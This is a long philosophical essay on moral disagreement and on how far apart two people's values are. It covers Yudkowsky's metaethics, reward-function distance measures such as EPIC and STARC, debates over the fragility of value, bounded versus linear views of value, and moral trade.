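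Two moralities can agree to three decimal places and still give opposite verdicts. Suppose each morality, fully unfolded, gives abortion a score, with a negative score meaning that it is wrong. If Bob's score is −0.0004 and Sally's is 0.0003, both round to zero, but abortion is wrong by his morality and permissible by hers. The important condition is therefore Bob's other one, that the moralities give similar answers on this particular issue. By this condition, two people can share a moral question about abortion but not about how to treat the dead, although they use "wrong" for both.

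### Disagreements that would never end

On Yudkowsky's account, a moral disagreement is real only if full reflection would end it. Suppose Bob and Sally give opposite verdicts on abortion. If their moralities would give the same verdict after full reflection, one of them is wrong now and they really disagree. If the verdicts would still differ, each may be right about their own morality, and they only seem to disagree.

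Chappell argues that two people could know everything, including what their own moralities imply, and still disagree about what they have reason to do. Davis's divergentism also allows this. Yudkowsky has to say that the two people are following different moralities. The reply about Bob's mistakes doesn't help him, because neither person is making any.

Yudkowsky could concede that Bob and Sally would still disagree in Stevenson's sense, because they want different laws. This would bring him closer to ordinary speech while giving up little of his account. He would find it harder to accommodate doubt about one's own idealised values. Someone may wonder whether even the values she would hold if she knew every fact and argument would be the right ones. On Yudkowsky's account, she can be wrong about what those values are, but once she knows them, she has nothing left to wonder about. This seems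 acceptable for most people, who will never know their idealised values. But the ideally coherent Caligula would know his, and if he said that torture is "right", his statement would be true in his own language.

### The psychopath's pill

As a test for extreme cases, Yudkowsky suggests that a psychopath still shares a moral frame of reference with other people if, fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that made him care about them. Yudkowsky says he would take such a pill himself if he learned that his own ability to care was damaged. He accepts that some psychopaths might refuse the pill no matter what anyone told them.

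The test is close to Lewis's idea of valuing. A psychopath who would take the pill doesn't care about other people but would want to, so Lewis would say he values their welfare. We can therefore count him as sharing a morality that has no effect on his present desires.

His reason for taking the pill matters, though. *The Meaning of Right* mentions persuading a psychopath that the pill would make him happier. If he took it only for that reason, he would end up with our values, but his old values would never have favoured them. Passing the test counts only if he wants the pill because of what it would do for other people, or because he now sees his indifference as a defect.

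In another of Yudkowsky's examples, three people find a pie, and one is a psychopath who insists on having it all. The other two might buy him off or outmanoeuvre him, but this would not make him share their values. Yudkowsky thinks a fair division gives each person a third even if one of them would never be persuaded, so he doesn't define fairness as whatever all three can accept.

### Paperclips and pencils

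Two machines, one built to maximise the number of paperclips and the other the number of pencils, do different things without disagreeing about what they should do. They may disagree about facts, such as how much steel a mine contains, and they may compete for the steel. But Yudkowsky thinks "should" has meaning only relative to some standard, so there is no further question, independent of any standard, about which of them *should* have it.

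He reached this view after years of trying to doubt all his moral beliefs at once, even wondering whether human life might have no value or negative value. He later realised that if he had known nothing about morality, he could not have rejected the rule "do whatever Emperor Ming says". He could tell that this rule was not what he was asking about, so he already knew something about the question.

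The argument shows that he had some standard, but not that the standard was as detailed as the huge computation he describes. On Wedgwood's theory, a person can reject Emperor Ming's rule because she doesn't plan to follow it, and still share a much thinner concept of "ought" with people who do. The machines may not even have that concept. If a paperclip maximiser only calculates how many paperclips each action would produce, it doesn't need the word "ought".

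Yudkowsky warns against saying that we have nothing to argue about with other humans and merely pursue different goals. This is a very strong claim, because it implies that no fact or argument could ever change the difference. He thinks people should reserve it for things like paperclip maximisers and not use it against opponents whose arguments they dislike.

### The baby-eaters

Yudkowsky also discusses imaginary aliens who eat their own babies and regard this as their highest ideal. In the discussion that accompanies *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, he argues that they have no view of morality at all, not even a horrifying one. If a computer translates their word for this ideal as "morality", the translation is wrong, because morality is about saving babies and their word is about eating them. With a better translation, we and the aliens would agree about which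 acts are moral and which are "babyeating", and we would both know that we find different things compelling.

Hare was willing to translate the islanders' word as "good" because they used it to commend, and the baby-eaters presumably commend things too. Yudkowsky thinks this isn't enough, because what a person would commend after hearing every argument is part of what her word means.

One participant replied that we could treat Spaniards in the same way. If we think morality is about protecting freedom, while Spaniards give more weight to family, duty and honour, we could say that Spaniards agree with us about morality and merely have a different interest in "familydutyhonoring". This would be absurd, since *ética* obviously means "ethics". The participant added that a supporter of slavery could use the same trick to dismiss abolitionists, by saying that morality is about the proper relationship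 between races and that abolitionists are talking about something else.

Yudkowsky's theory lets him treat these cases differently. A Spaniard who puts family first and an American who puts freedom first can each be moved by the other's reasons. Many slaveholders might have become abolitionists if they had reflected properly, but no argument would move the baby-eaters. So whether "morality" is a correct translation depends on what would persuade people, and present opinions are only a rough guide to that.

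But lexicographers translated *ética* correctly without knowing how any Spaniard's values would look after a million years of thought. They relied on what they could observe, such as whether people used the word to blame one another, raise their children and decide what to do. If they later discovered that Spaniards' and Americans' idealised values would diverge, they probably would not change the translation. This suggests that "ethics" has an ordinary meaning that people can share without sharing idealised values, even if Yudkowsky is right that the baby-eaters would have nothing to learn from us.

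### Relativism under another name?

Other participants argued that Yudkowsky was a relativist, although he rejected the label. If we prefer to save babies and the aliens prefer to eat them, the only reason to act on our preference rather than theirs seems to be that it is ours.

Yudkowsky agrees that anyone who gave this answer would be a relativist. His own answer is that children should live and be happy, not die, and it does not mention humans or their preferences. Human psychology explains why we find this answer compelling, but it is not part of the answer. He also denies that eating babies would become right if humans came to want it. A relativist who ties rightness to whatever humans want at the time would have to say that it would become right.

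Yudkowsky's critics understood this distinction but were not satisfied. One pointed out that he could have called countless other computations "right", and that he chose this one because human brains contain it. Another said that he uses "morality" where relativists would say "the morality that humans in fact have". The post that began the discussion similarly objects that learning how humans came by their values would give an alien no reason to adopt them, so Yudkowsky's moral facts lack the influence over other minds that the strongest kind of realist expects.

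Yudkowsky treats "right" much as Putnam treats "water" in his Twin Earth story. He can say that murder would be wrong whatever anyone wanted, but he must also accept that the baby-eaters speak truly in their own language when they praise eating babies, just as people on Twin Earth do when they call their own liquid "water".

Yudkowsky's view is close to what Dreier (2009) calls Indexical Relativism in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*. On that view, the content of certain words depends partly on the context in which someone uses them. Dreier thinks the difficulty of explaining disagreement is a problem for such views. Yudkowsky avoids the cruder forms of relativism, because neither a pill that altered his values nor a change of fashion would change what he now means by "right". But if two speakers' idealised values differ, each can still be correct by their own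 standard, whatever we call the theory.

### Are humans similar enough?

The answer therefore depends on how much humans have in common. In 2008, Yudkowsky saw good reason to hope that the idealised values of neurologically normal people overlap a great deal, and to doubt that any present disagreement was permanent. He pointed to humans' shared psychology and to their liking for symmetry, simplicity and rules that apply to everyone. For example, if three ordinary people find a pie, all of them will think of dividing it into thirds. He thought that after learning every fact and thinking for a million years, people might agree much more than they do in a heated argument, but he added that they might not.

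This is far from showing that they would share one morality. Dividing a pie equally can occur to everyone, and they can still disagree about whether the hungriest person or the person who baked it should get more. As MacAskill and Moorhouse argued, knowing the facts and being consistent may leave many details of a moral view open.

Whether two people share a moral question can depend on whether they must match on their whole morality or only on the parts relevant to the issue. Suppose, for illustration, that a morality has 40 independent settings and that two people have a 95 per cent chance of matching on each. Their chance of matching on all 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. But if an issue depends on only three of the settings, their chance of matching on those is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. They would probably not have the same morality, but on issues like this one they would usually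 be right to argue as if they were asking the same question.

Arbital's later account is closer to this picture. It identifies what a speaker means by "right" with that speaker's own extrapolated volition, and adds that it "seems unlikely" that every human embodies the same implicit moral questions. Alice and Bob may therefore expect their extrapolated volitions to conflict. If Alice wants a powerful machine to act on hers, she can't persuade Carol just by saying that morality requires it. Carol would need a reason to think that her own extrapolated volition is closer to Alice's than to Bob's. Arbital suggests that they all settle on extrapolating everyone's volition.

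Arbital compares this with two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program his figure into a machine, but they might both accept a machine that calculated the mass from the evidence. The comparison works politically, since people can agree on a procedure before they know its result. But both scientists want to know the mass of the same particle. If Alice and Bob have different implicit questions, the procedure will give them a joint decision, and whoever dislikes it need not have been mistaken about anything.

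So Bob's looser standard replaces the hope that all humanity shares one moral question. People can only guess whether two moralities meet that standard, because nobody can fully work them out and compare them. The best available evidence that two people have different questions is that they agree on the facts, understand each other's arguments, and still disagree as much as before. The students who read about the framed man may have been in that position, but they had spent only minutes on the case.

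Even so, Sally and Bob have good reason to start by assuming that they share a question. If they are wrong, they will usually have wasted some time talking, but if they wrongly assume that they don't share one, each may ignore the person who could have shown them their mistake. This reason is weaker when delay is harmful, as it would be for the two people trying to reason with the psychopath while he ate the pie.

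## Measuring the distance between value functions

The rescue captains who differ only over a 60 or 61 per cent chance have very similar values, though not formally equivalent ones. There are several ways to measure the distance between two value functions. For some pairs of people, one method gives almost no distance and another gives the greatest distance possible.

### Agreement over a list of options

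The simplest method is to have two people score the same options and correlate their scores. A *rank correlation* uses only the order of the options. It is 1 if both people put them in the same order and −1 if their orders are reversed. The *Pearson correlation* uses the scores themselves. It is 1 only if one person's scores are a positive affine transformation of the other's, so it ignores differences that could never affect a choice between gambles. The captains who scored the outcomes of the mine rescue (0, 6, 10) and (0, 3, 10) have a rank correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of 0.94.

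Both figures depend on which options are on the list. Suppose Rhea and Pia are judging possible societies by how much pleasure people have, *p*, and how much contact with reality, *r*. (People have contact with reality if they really have the friends and make the discoveries they think they do.) Rhea values *p* × *r*, and Pia values only *p*. We ask them about three familiar societies, where (*p*, *r*) is (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Rhea scores them 1, 4 and 9, and Pia scores them 1, 2 and 3. Their rank correlation is 1 and their Pearson correlation is 0.99, which could suggest that they have nearly the same values, even though Pia gives no weight to contact with reality.

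Now suppose a society has ten units of resources to divide between the two goods, so that *p* + *r* = 10. Pia chooses (10, 0), in which everyone lives in a blissful dream. Rhea scores that society at 0 and would choose (5, 5), which she scores at 25. If we spread the options evenly from (0, 10) to (10, 0), the Pearson correlation between Pia's scores and Rhea's is exactly zero, because Pia's keep rising while Rhea's rise to the middle and then fall.

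### Removing differences that do not matter

Machine-learning researchers have studied a harder version of this problem. They often train a machine with a *reward function*, which gives a number to each step from one situation to another. They may have to learn this function from human behaviour or opinions, and they want to know how close the learned function is to the one people have. Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work, because two reward functions can assign very different numbers and still make the same behaviour best.

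For example, one function might give a walker ten points for reaching a mountain hut. Another might also give a point for every kilometre towards the hut and take one away for every kilometre away from it. If we ignore discounting, the extra points on any walk to the hut depend only on where it began, so they don't change how routes from the same starting point rank. Researchers call this *potential shaping*. It adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for going from situation *s* to *s*′, where Φ is any function that scores situations and γ is the discount factor, which sets how quickly later rewards lose value.

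Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a measure called EPIC, which removes shaping before it compares anything. It converts each reward function *R* into a standard form,

*C*(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)],

where *a* is the action taken, E is an average, and the capital letters inside the brackets stand for randomly drawn situations and actions. Any shaping in the first term cancels out against the averages. EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which also removes differences of scale. The distance is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for opposite ones. A single choice between societies has no steps to shape, so only the correlation matters for Rhea and Pia. Their distance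 is 0.07 on the familiar societies and 0.71 on the ones with ten units to divide.

Gleave and colleagues proved that if the EPIC distance *D* is small, then acting on one function loses little by the standard of the other. The loss is at most 16*K*‖*R*‖*D*/(1 − γ), where ‖*R*‖ is the overall size of the rewards. *K* depends on how well the comparison covers the steps an agent would take if it did the best it could by either function. If those steps were rare in the comparison, *K* is large and the guarantee is weak, and if they were missing, there is no guarantee. The comparison of familiar societies had this problem because Pia's favourite society was not on the list, so we can't infer from the distance of 0.07 what would happen if she could choose it.

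*STARC*, a later family of measures, also removes differences in how a function spreads reward over the possible results of one action. Suppose someone can toss a fair coin. A function that gives ten points for heads and none for tails will never lead to a different decision from one that gives five points either way. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, convert each function to a standard form *c*(*R*) without shaping or differences of this kind, divide it by its size *n*, and measure the distance *m* between the results:

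*d*(*R*₁, *R*₂) = *m*(*s*(*R*₁), *s*(*R*₂)), where *s*(*R*) = *c*(*R*)/*n*(*c*(*R*)).

This distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all *policies* (rules for what to do in each situation) in the same order. To calculate it, we have to know how likely each action is to lead to each result, or be able to sample the results. EPIC doesn't use this information, so that its results will carry over to new environments. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) had already proposed a version of EPIC that does use it, partly because EPIC can evaluate a learned function on situations unlike any in its training, where its outputs may be inaccurate.

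Skalse and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss is small if and only if the STARC distance is small. They measure the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst available policies. EPIC offers no such guarantee, because its limit on the loss depends on the size of the numbers in the reward function. If every available policy earns nearly the same reward, a loss that is tiny beside those numbers could equal the whole gap. In tests on 49,152 pairs of functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for the 2022 version and 0.856 for a comparable STARC measure.

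*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) applies EPIC's principle that functions differing only by shaping should count as the same to cases where transitions between situations are sparse. But no refinement can make the distance independent of the available options. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the next situation were random whatever anyone did, every policy would do equally well, so even acting on opposite values would make the outcome no worse.

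### Loss

We often want to know how much one person would lose if another got their way. Let *a*\* be the available option that A ranks highest, *b*\* the one that B ranks highest, and *z* a baseline, such as an empty universe. Then

loss to A = [*A*(*a*\*) − *A*(*b*\*)] / [*A*(*a*\*) − *A*(*z*)].

The loss is 0 if A likes B's choice as much as her own, 1 if she thinks it just as good as the baseline, and more than 1 if she thinks it worse. Multiplying A's scores by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the loss. If A's loss is 4 per cent, she would accept up to a 4 per cent risk of ending up with the baseline to get her own favourite world instead of B's.

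Unlike EPIC and STARC, loss can be asymmetric. With ten units to divide and a baseline of (0, 0), Rhea loses (25 − 0)/(25 − 0), or 100 per cent, if Pia chooses. If Rhea chooses, Pia gets 5 instead of 10 and loses only 50 per cent. Among the three familiar societies, both would choose (3, 3), so neither would lose anything.

Loss may also depend on a choice that B doesn't care about. Suppose a society could have up to five units of each good without giving up any of the other. Pia would choose five units of pleasure and might let a coin decide how much contact with reality people had. Rhea could then lose everything or nothing, depending on the coin.

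Suppose Mona and Gil both value music and gardens. Mona gives music a weight of 0.51 and gardens 0.49, and Gil's weights are the other way round. If they have ten units to divide, Mona will spend all ten on music and Gil will spend all ten on gardens. Their favourite worlds have nothing in common, and they rank the possible divisions in opposite orders. But Mona scores her own choice at 5.1 and Gil's at 4.9. If the baseline is a world with neither music nor gardens, her loss from getting Gil's choice instead of her own is 0.2/5.1, or about 4 per cent.

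| Who is choosing, and from what | Pearson correlation | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rhea and Pia, three familiar societies | 0.99 | None for either |
| Rhea and Pia, ten units to divide | 0 | 100% for Rhea, 50% for Pia |
| Mona and Gil, ten units to divide | −1 | 4% for each |
| Mona and Gil, when they may also waste units | 0.998 | 4% for each |

The size of the loss depends heavily on the baseline. If Mona and Gil have to spend all ten units and the baseline is Mona's least favourite division, her loss is 100 per cent, because Gil's choice is the worst one available to her. Skalse and colleagues' measure would also give this result. If wasting everything is also possible, their baseline becomes the world with neither good, and Mona's loss from Gil's favourite is again 4 per cent. Their worst case is still nearly 8 per cent, because it covers every change that Gil would accept, including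 a move from ten units of music to 9.6 units of gardens with the rest wasted, which he would like equally well.

An outside baseline seems better for our purposes. Someone who says that another person's values would ruin the world presumably means that the result would be hardly better than nothing, and Mona can't say that about a world full of gardens.

### Is value fragile?

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something with detailed human values shapes it. He imagines a mind that has nearly all our values but lacks our dislike of repetition, so it spends eternity replaying one superb experience. Another mind cares about the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not about actually doing either. A third makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so there is nobody to enjoy them.

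Yudkowsky argues that boredom is a particular product of human evolution, so even a very intelligent mind need not find endless repetition pointless. In his view, most possible minds that maximise something would explore only while exploring was useful, and would then repeat the best thing they had found.

His examples resemble Rhea's values. If the worth of a future is the product of several things, removing any one leaves nothing. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites the researcher Katja Grace's reply that these are very specific ways for values to be slightly different. Yudkowsky himself wrote that "Not every single blow will shatter all value". We can't infer from a few disastrous omissions that most small changes would be disastrous.

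Yudkowsky has sometimes made the broader claim too. According to Carlsmith, he has suggested that if an exact definition of worthwhile happiness took up 1,000 bytes, altering it would make the value of the result fall rapidly. But the length of an edit is a poor guide to how much value is lost. Deleting "× *r*" turns Rhea's values into Pia's, and Rhea loses everything. Mona loses 4 per cent when her values are turned into Gil's, although that takes a longer edit.

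*On the fragility of values* argues that values are fairly robust once somebody has fully specified them. Suppose *U* is what we value and a machine maximises *U* + *W*, where *W* is something irrelevant. Let *u*\* be the best option by *U* and *x* the one the machine chooses. Since the machine prefers *x*,

*U*(*x*) + *W*(*x*) ≥ *U*(*u*\*) + *W*(*u*\*), so *U*(*u*\*) − *U*(*x*) ≤ *W*(*x*) − *W*(*u*\*).

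The most we can lose is therefore the difference between the highest and lowest values of *W*. If *W* varies by at most one unit and the best world is 100 units better than the baseline, we can't lose more than 1 per cent of that gain, however powerful the machine is.

This shows that a small difference need not become vast under strong optimisation if it stays small on every available option. The difference between Mona's and Gil's scores never exceeds 0.2. Pia's scores also stay fairly close to Rhea's on the familiar societies, but at (10, 0) Pia's score is 10 and Rhea's is 0. When there are ten units to divide, the difference between their functions varies by more than Rhea's entire range.

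Strong optimisation matters because it finds such options. Suppose Pia must pick her favourite from a random set of ways to divide the ten units. With two options, Rhea's expected loss is 33 per cent, the same as if the choice were random. With ten it is 70 per cent, and with a hundred it is 96 per cent. If Gil's options increase in the same way, Mona's expected loss rises from 2 per cent to just under 4 per cent and can go no higher.

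The general argument for fragility, which Carlsmith explains but does not fully endorse, is called *extremal Goodhart*. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. Two value functions may be correlated across ordinary options, but someone who optimises hard will search a far larger space, where the correlation may not hold. If it doesn't, A should expect the best possible world by B's standard to be about as good, by her own standard, as a random world. Yudkowsky thinks a random arrangement of matter is worthless, so he expects to lose nearly everything of value.

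As Carlsmith says, this argument needs a much better account of when and why the correlation breaks down. It also depends on how good a random world is. Gil's favourite is worse by Mona's standard than a random division between music and gardens, but she doesn't lose much because every division is good. To apply the argument to people, we have to show that their favourite worlds would be very different and also know how each person would score the other's.

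### Moral systems in familiar and unfamiliar cases

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, thinks that moral systems agree in everyday life because people developed them from the same everyday cases. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of strict rules all say we should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor. But if we push their principles far enough, the utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer might have everyone singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Alexander compares this to the railway around San Francisco. It doesn't matter which train you take between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs.

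Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) make the same point mathematically in *No Easy Eutopia*. Many different curves can pass through the same few points and then diverge widely. Theories of well-being tend to agree about practical cases because philosophers reject those that get these cases wrong. This is also why Hooker was not surprised that Parfit's three theories agreed.

So everyday agreement is poor evidence that two people's values are close over all possible options, but it isn't evidence that they are far apart either. Applying a simple principle without correction would also produce Alexander's extremes, and people may correct the principle as they idealise their values. A utilitarian who is horrified by the rats on heroin can revise her theory through reflective equilibrium. Her critics may be horrified too, and might make the same change.

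### Are humans paperclip maximisers to one another?

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why the argument for the fragility of value wouldn't also apply to other people. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with happy lives inside experience machines. Yudkowsky regards both outcomes as catastrophic. If the friends would keep these views after reflection, they seem to be in the same position relative to him as a machine that fills the universe with paperclips.

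Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians who disagree about which pleasure is best. One group would fill the galaxies with "hedonium-1", matter arranged to produce its favourite kind of bliss, and another would fill them with "hedonium-2". A person's values might also change a little when he reads a book, falls in love or has indigestion. Someone who took the fragility of value seriously enough would trust only his present self with the future.

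Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks many of its assumptions are questionable, and that a great many humans would produce something far better than paperclips. But he also thinks it would be convenient to assume, without evidence, that people would converge closely enough to avoid the problem.

Whether the two groups of utilitarians are paperclip maximisers to each other depends on how much each values the other's bliss. If the first group thinks hedonium-2 is 97 per cent as good as hedonium-1, it loses 3 per cent of the possible value when the second group gets the universe. If it thinks hedonium-2 isn't really pleasure at all, it loses everything. Each group's favourite world is the same in both cases. It seems more likely that someone who values one intense pleasure will see a lot of value in another, although a theory with a sharp cut-off between real and false pleasures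 would not allow this.

Classical and negative utilitarians are another of Carlsmith's examples. Strict negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering, so they would be happy with an empty universe, which classical utilitarians would consider a total loss. But if classical utilitarians filled the universe with bliss and no suffering, strict negative utilitarians would consider it just as good as an empty one, though they would have good reason to worry beforehand that some suffering would occur. A single distance between the two theories would hide this asymmetry.

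People's partiality may be a bigger problem than their moral theories. If Ann cares only about herself, she may use the whole universe for her own purposes, and Beth, who is just as selfish, will lose nearly everything even though they have the same morality. Forethought doubts that we can rely on Ann running out of things she wants for herself and spending the rest on others. Billionaires' wealth would bring in about $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, but they give away only about $50 billion. Some selfish desires may also have no limit, such as a desire to own more galaxies than a rival.

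Even so, most people's values are less bad for most others than a paperclip maximiser's would be. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to leave anyone alive. A human dictator with ordinary affections would probably want other people to exist and enjoy themselves, and to have many of the things they want. They might still lose a lot, particularly by the standard of someone who wants to use every galaxy in the best possible way.

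Much of the danger in these examples comes from giving one person control of everything. Carlsmith points out that people have never had identical values and have relied partly on checks and balances, so they have rarely had to find out what their neighbours would do with unlimited power. A commenter on his essay adds that if sharing the world with people whose values differ from ours were always bad for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, which seems wrong. But Carlsmith also warns that a balance of power among agents who care nothing for us would not help us much, since living among rival staple and drawing-pin maximisers would be only slightly better than living under one paperclip maximiser.

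### Bounded and unbounded values

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible. They give extinction a value of 0 and a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. The value of any other future is then 1 minus its loss. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) guesses that if humanity survives, the future will be less than 10 per cent as good as it could have been.

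As part of their argument, Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5, but the expected value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Even a future better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034, while the very best ones score about 0.48. They compare this with a person whose life is going well except for chronic pain or severe depression. Her well-being may be much closer to the average than to that of someone with no such problem.

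The model helps explain how a single flaw could ruin a future, but it assumes that the factors multiply. If we averaged the five factors instead, the typical future would score about a half. Rhea's and Mona's values also differ in whether the factors multiply or add, and most people's values probably contain some of each. For example, a world without consciousness may be worth nothing, while one without opera is only a little worse.

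On a *linear* view, twice as much of a good thing is always twice as good. Our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so if they made only the Milky Way wonderful, someone with a linear view would say they had achieved about one 20-billionth of what was possible. She would also want them to use every galaxy in almost exactly the right way. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources are probably far better than most others, just as a few experiences seem far better than the rest. So if two people with linear views disagree about the best use, each may think almost all the possible value is lost if the other gets control.

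On a *bounded* view, there is a limit to how good things can get. A "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people in our solar system might already achieve most of the possible value. If so, someone with this view would hardly mind if other people used most of the universe for their own projects.

But bounded views can be fussy too. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can make only a tiny difference to the total. The curve is almost straight over so small a range, so the view behaves like a linear one. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on whether the view counts good and bad things separately. Suppose the upper limit is 1 and the lower limit is −1, and that one star system of good things scores 0.5 and one of bad things scores −0.5. Our descendants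 settle 10²² star systems and fill all but one with good things. If we count separately, the good things score almost 1 and the bad things −0.5, so a single bad system removes half the value. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, the loss is negligible.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think this last kind of view is easygoing but not very plausible. It implies that if a future contains enormous amounts of good and bad that cancel out, adding one small utopia could take it from no better than extinction to nearly as good as possible.

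Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their conclusion isn't intuitive. If common-sense utopia has a value below 0.6, then a 60 per cent chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than common-sense utopia for certain. Most people would surely be appalled by that gamble. They may think it wrong to take such risks with other people's lives, whatever the outcomes are worth, but they may also think that common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.6. In that case, getting it instead of the best feasible future would lose less than 40 per cent of the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill have shown that views like this are hard to state without odd implications, but this doesn't show that people would give them up on reflection. Linear views also have odd implications, since they can imply that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better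 than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

### How far trade reduces the loss

So far one person has chosen for everyone. If Rhea and Pia each control five of the ten units, Pia will spend hers on pleasure, and Rhea can spend hers on contact with reality. If both goods go to the same people, the result is (5, 5), Rhea's favourite society, so she loses nothing. If they run separate societies and Rhea judges each one by itself, she will think Pia's society worthless and lose half of the value she could have had.

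People with different values can often do better through *moral trade*, where they make exchanges that each side thinks improve the world. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. On a larger scale, people who want common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to total utilitarians. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, even if one was much smaller than the other. Groups could also create "hybrid goods", which satisfy both sets of values. For example, if one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they might fill a world with people who are both blissful and wise.

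Deals like these work best when people want different things or have bounded values. Two groups with linear views would probably gain little, because each wants to use every galaxy in its own particular way. People with similar values may also have less to trade. Forethought imagines that Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob could probably each make a better deal with Claudia than with each other.

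Mona and Gil are an extreme case because their scores for any division of the ten units add up to ten, so one can gain only what the other loses and no trade can help both. This hardly matters, because each loses only 2 per cent if they split the units equally. Two people can therefore have nothing to gain from trade because their values are already close enough.

Trade also depends on who has power and how they are willing to use it. If only a few people control the future, there may be nobody to bargain for other people's values. And bargaining creates opportunities for threats, as Cederborg showed with his 1 per cent who wanted to create a hell. Alice, who doesn't care about animals, could threaten to mistreat them unless Bob gives her what she wants. If he gives in, he has to give something up to get what he would have had if she didn't exist. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat.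 For anyone who counts good and bad things separately up to a low limit, carrying out such threats in even a tiny part of the universe could outweigh all the gains from trade.

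## Where a difference of degree becomes a difference in kind

If Gil got his way, Mona would lose 4 per cent of the value she could have had, whereas Rhea would lose all of hers if Pia got her way. Both losses lie on a single scale, and we could invent a pair of people for any point between them. Yet many of us feel that somewhere along this scale a difference of degree between two people's values becomes a difference in kind, much as cooling water turns to ice at zero degrees. Philosophers have suggested several points where this might happen.

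### When no argument could move either side

Perhaps two people's values differ in kind when no fact or argument could bring either person's values closer to the other's. Yudkowsky uses roughly this test in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. He argues that a psychopath who would take a pill to make himself care about others shares our morality, but a paperclip maximiser does not.

However, the size of a difference doesn't determine whether argument can remove it. The two sisters who weigh family loyalty slightly differently might know the same facts and never get any closer, but nobody would say that their values differ in kind. A slaveholder is much further from his abolitionist opponents, yet argument might persuade him to agree with them completely.

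People can also disagree permanently within one morality. Suppose two judges accept exactly the same principles, including one against cruel punishment, but disagree about whether solitary confinement is cruel. If the principles are too vague to settle this, more information may not help. Davis points out that a relativist can't easily explain the disagreement by saying that each judge is right by her own standards, because their standards are the same. The relativist could give each judge further standards for interpreting the first ones, but those may be just as vague and need a third set to interpret them. Davis concludes that even relativists should allow for permanent disagreement between people who share a moral framework. If Davis is right, we can't infer from permanent disagreement that two people hold different moralities, let alone values of different kinds.

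The test would still help people decide when to stop arguing, although only someone who had heard every argument could apply it with confidence.

### When nobody could interpret the other's values

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) asked whether people could think in ways so alien that we could not translate what they said. He started from an ordinary misunderstanding. A ketch and a yawl are both two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. A friend watches a ketch go by and says "Look at that handsome yawl". If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he probably uses "yawl" for what we call a ketch, rather than having mistaken one kind of boat for the other.

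We can't find out what someone means without knowing a good deal about what they believe, or find out what they believe without knowing what they mean. Davidson thought we could only get started by assuming that other people mostly agree with us. He called this charity and thought we have no choice about it, because if we want to understand others, "we must count them right in most matters".

So if aliens made noises that we could not translate at all, we would have no good reason to believe they were speaking. If translation failed only in places, we could use the parts we had translated to understand the failures, but we would have no principled way to tell whether the aliens had different concepts or merely different opinions. Davidson thought that if we can't make sense of two conceptual schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either, so he did not conclude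 that everybody shares one scheme.

A similar argument seems to apply to values. If we could make no sense of what a creature was trying to do, we would have no reason to say it had values. So we could never discover values that were different in kind by being impossible to interpret. At most, the threshold of interpretability separates creatures with values from everything else.

It is less clear that understanding others requires agreeing with them about what is good. Davidson's argument relied on the sentences people accept as true, and he mentioned only in passing that a fuller theory would include their wishes and intentions. A paperclip maximiser would agree with us about steel, magnets and arithmetic, and we could tell which of any two worlds it would prefer by counting the paperclips. It would be easier to interpret than most people. So if its values differ from ours in kind, that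 cannot be because we are unable to understand them.

### When the content is not recognisably moral

The philosopher Philippa Foot thought that some things could not be the content of a moral judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, she began with pride, arguing in 1959 that it would make no sense to be proud of laying one hand over the other three times in an hour. It would make sense if a stroke had made the movement difficult, because then it would be an achievement. She made a similar argument about "good". A man might say that he has a duty to clasp his hands three times in an hour, and praise others who do it, but without some special background he would not really be judging anything good.

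Foot's opponent was Hare, who held that a person's moral principles are the universal principles he acts on. *Is Moral a Dirty Word* reports her reply that a rule against treading on the lines between paving stones would not be a moral principle, even if someone always obeyed it and expected everyone else to. She suggested that moral principles have to be serious and concern human good and harm. Hare and Foot would both count the islanders in his story as having a morality, but Hare would do so because they use their word to commend people, while Foot could do so because boldness and scalps have something to do with danger and safety.

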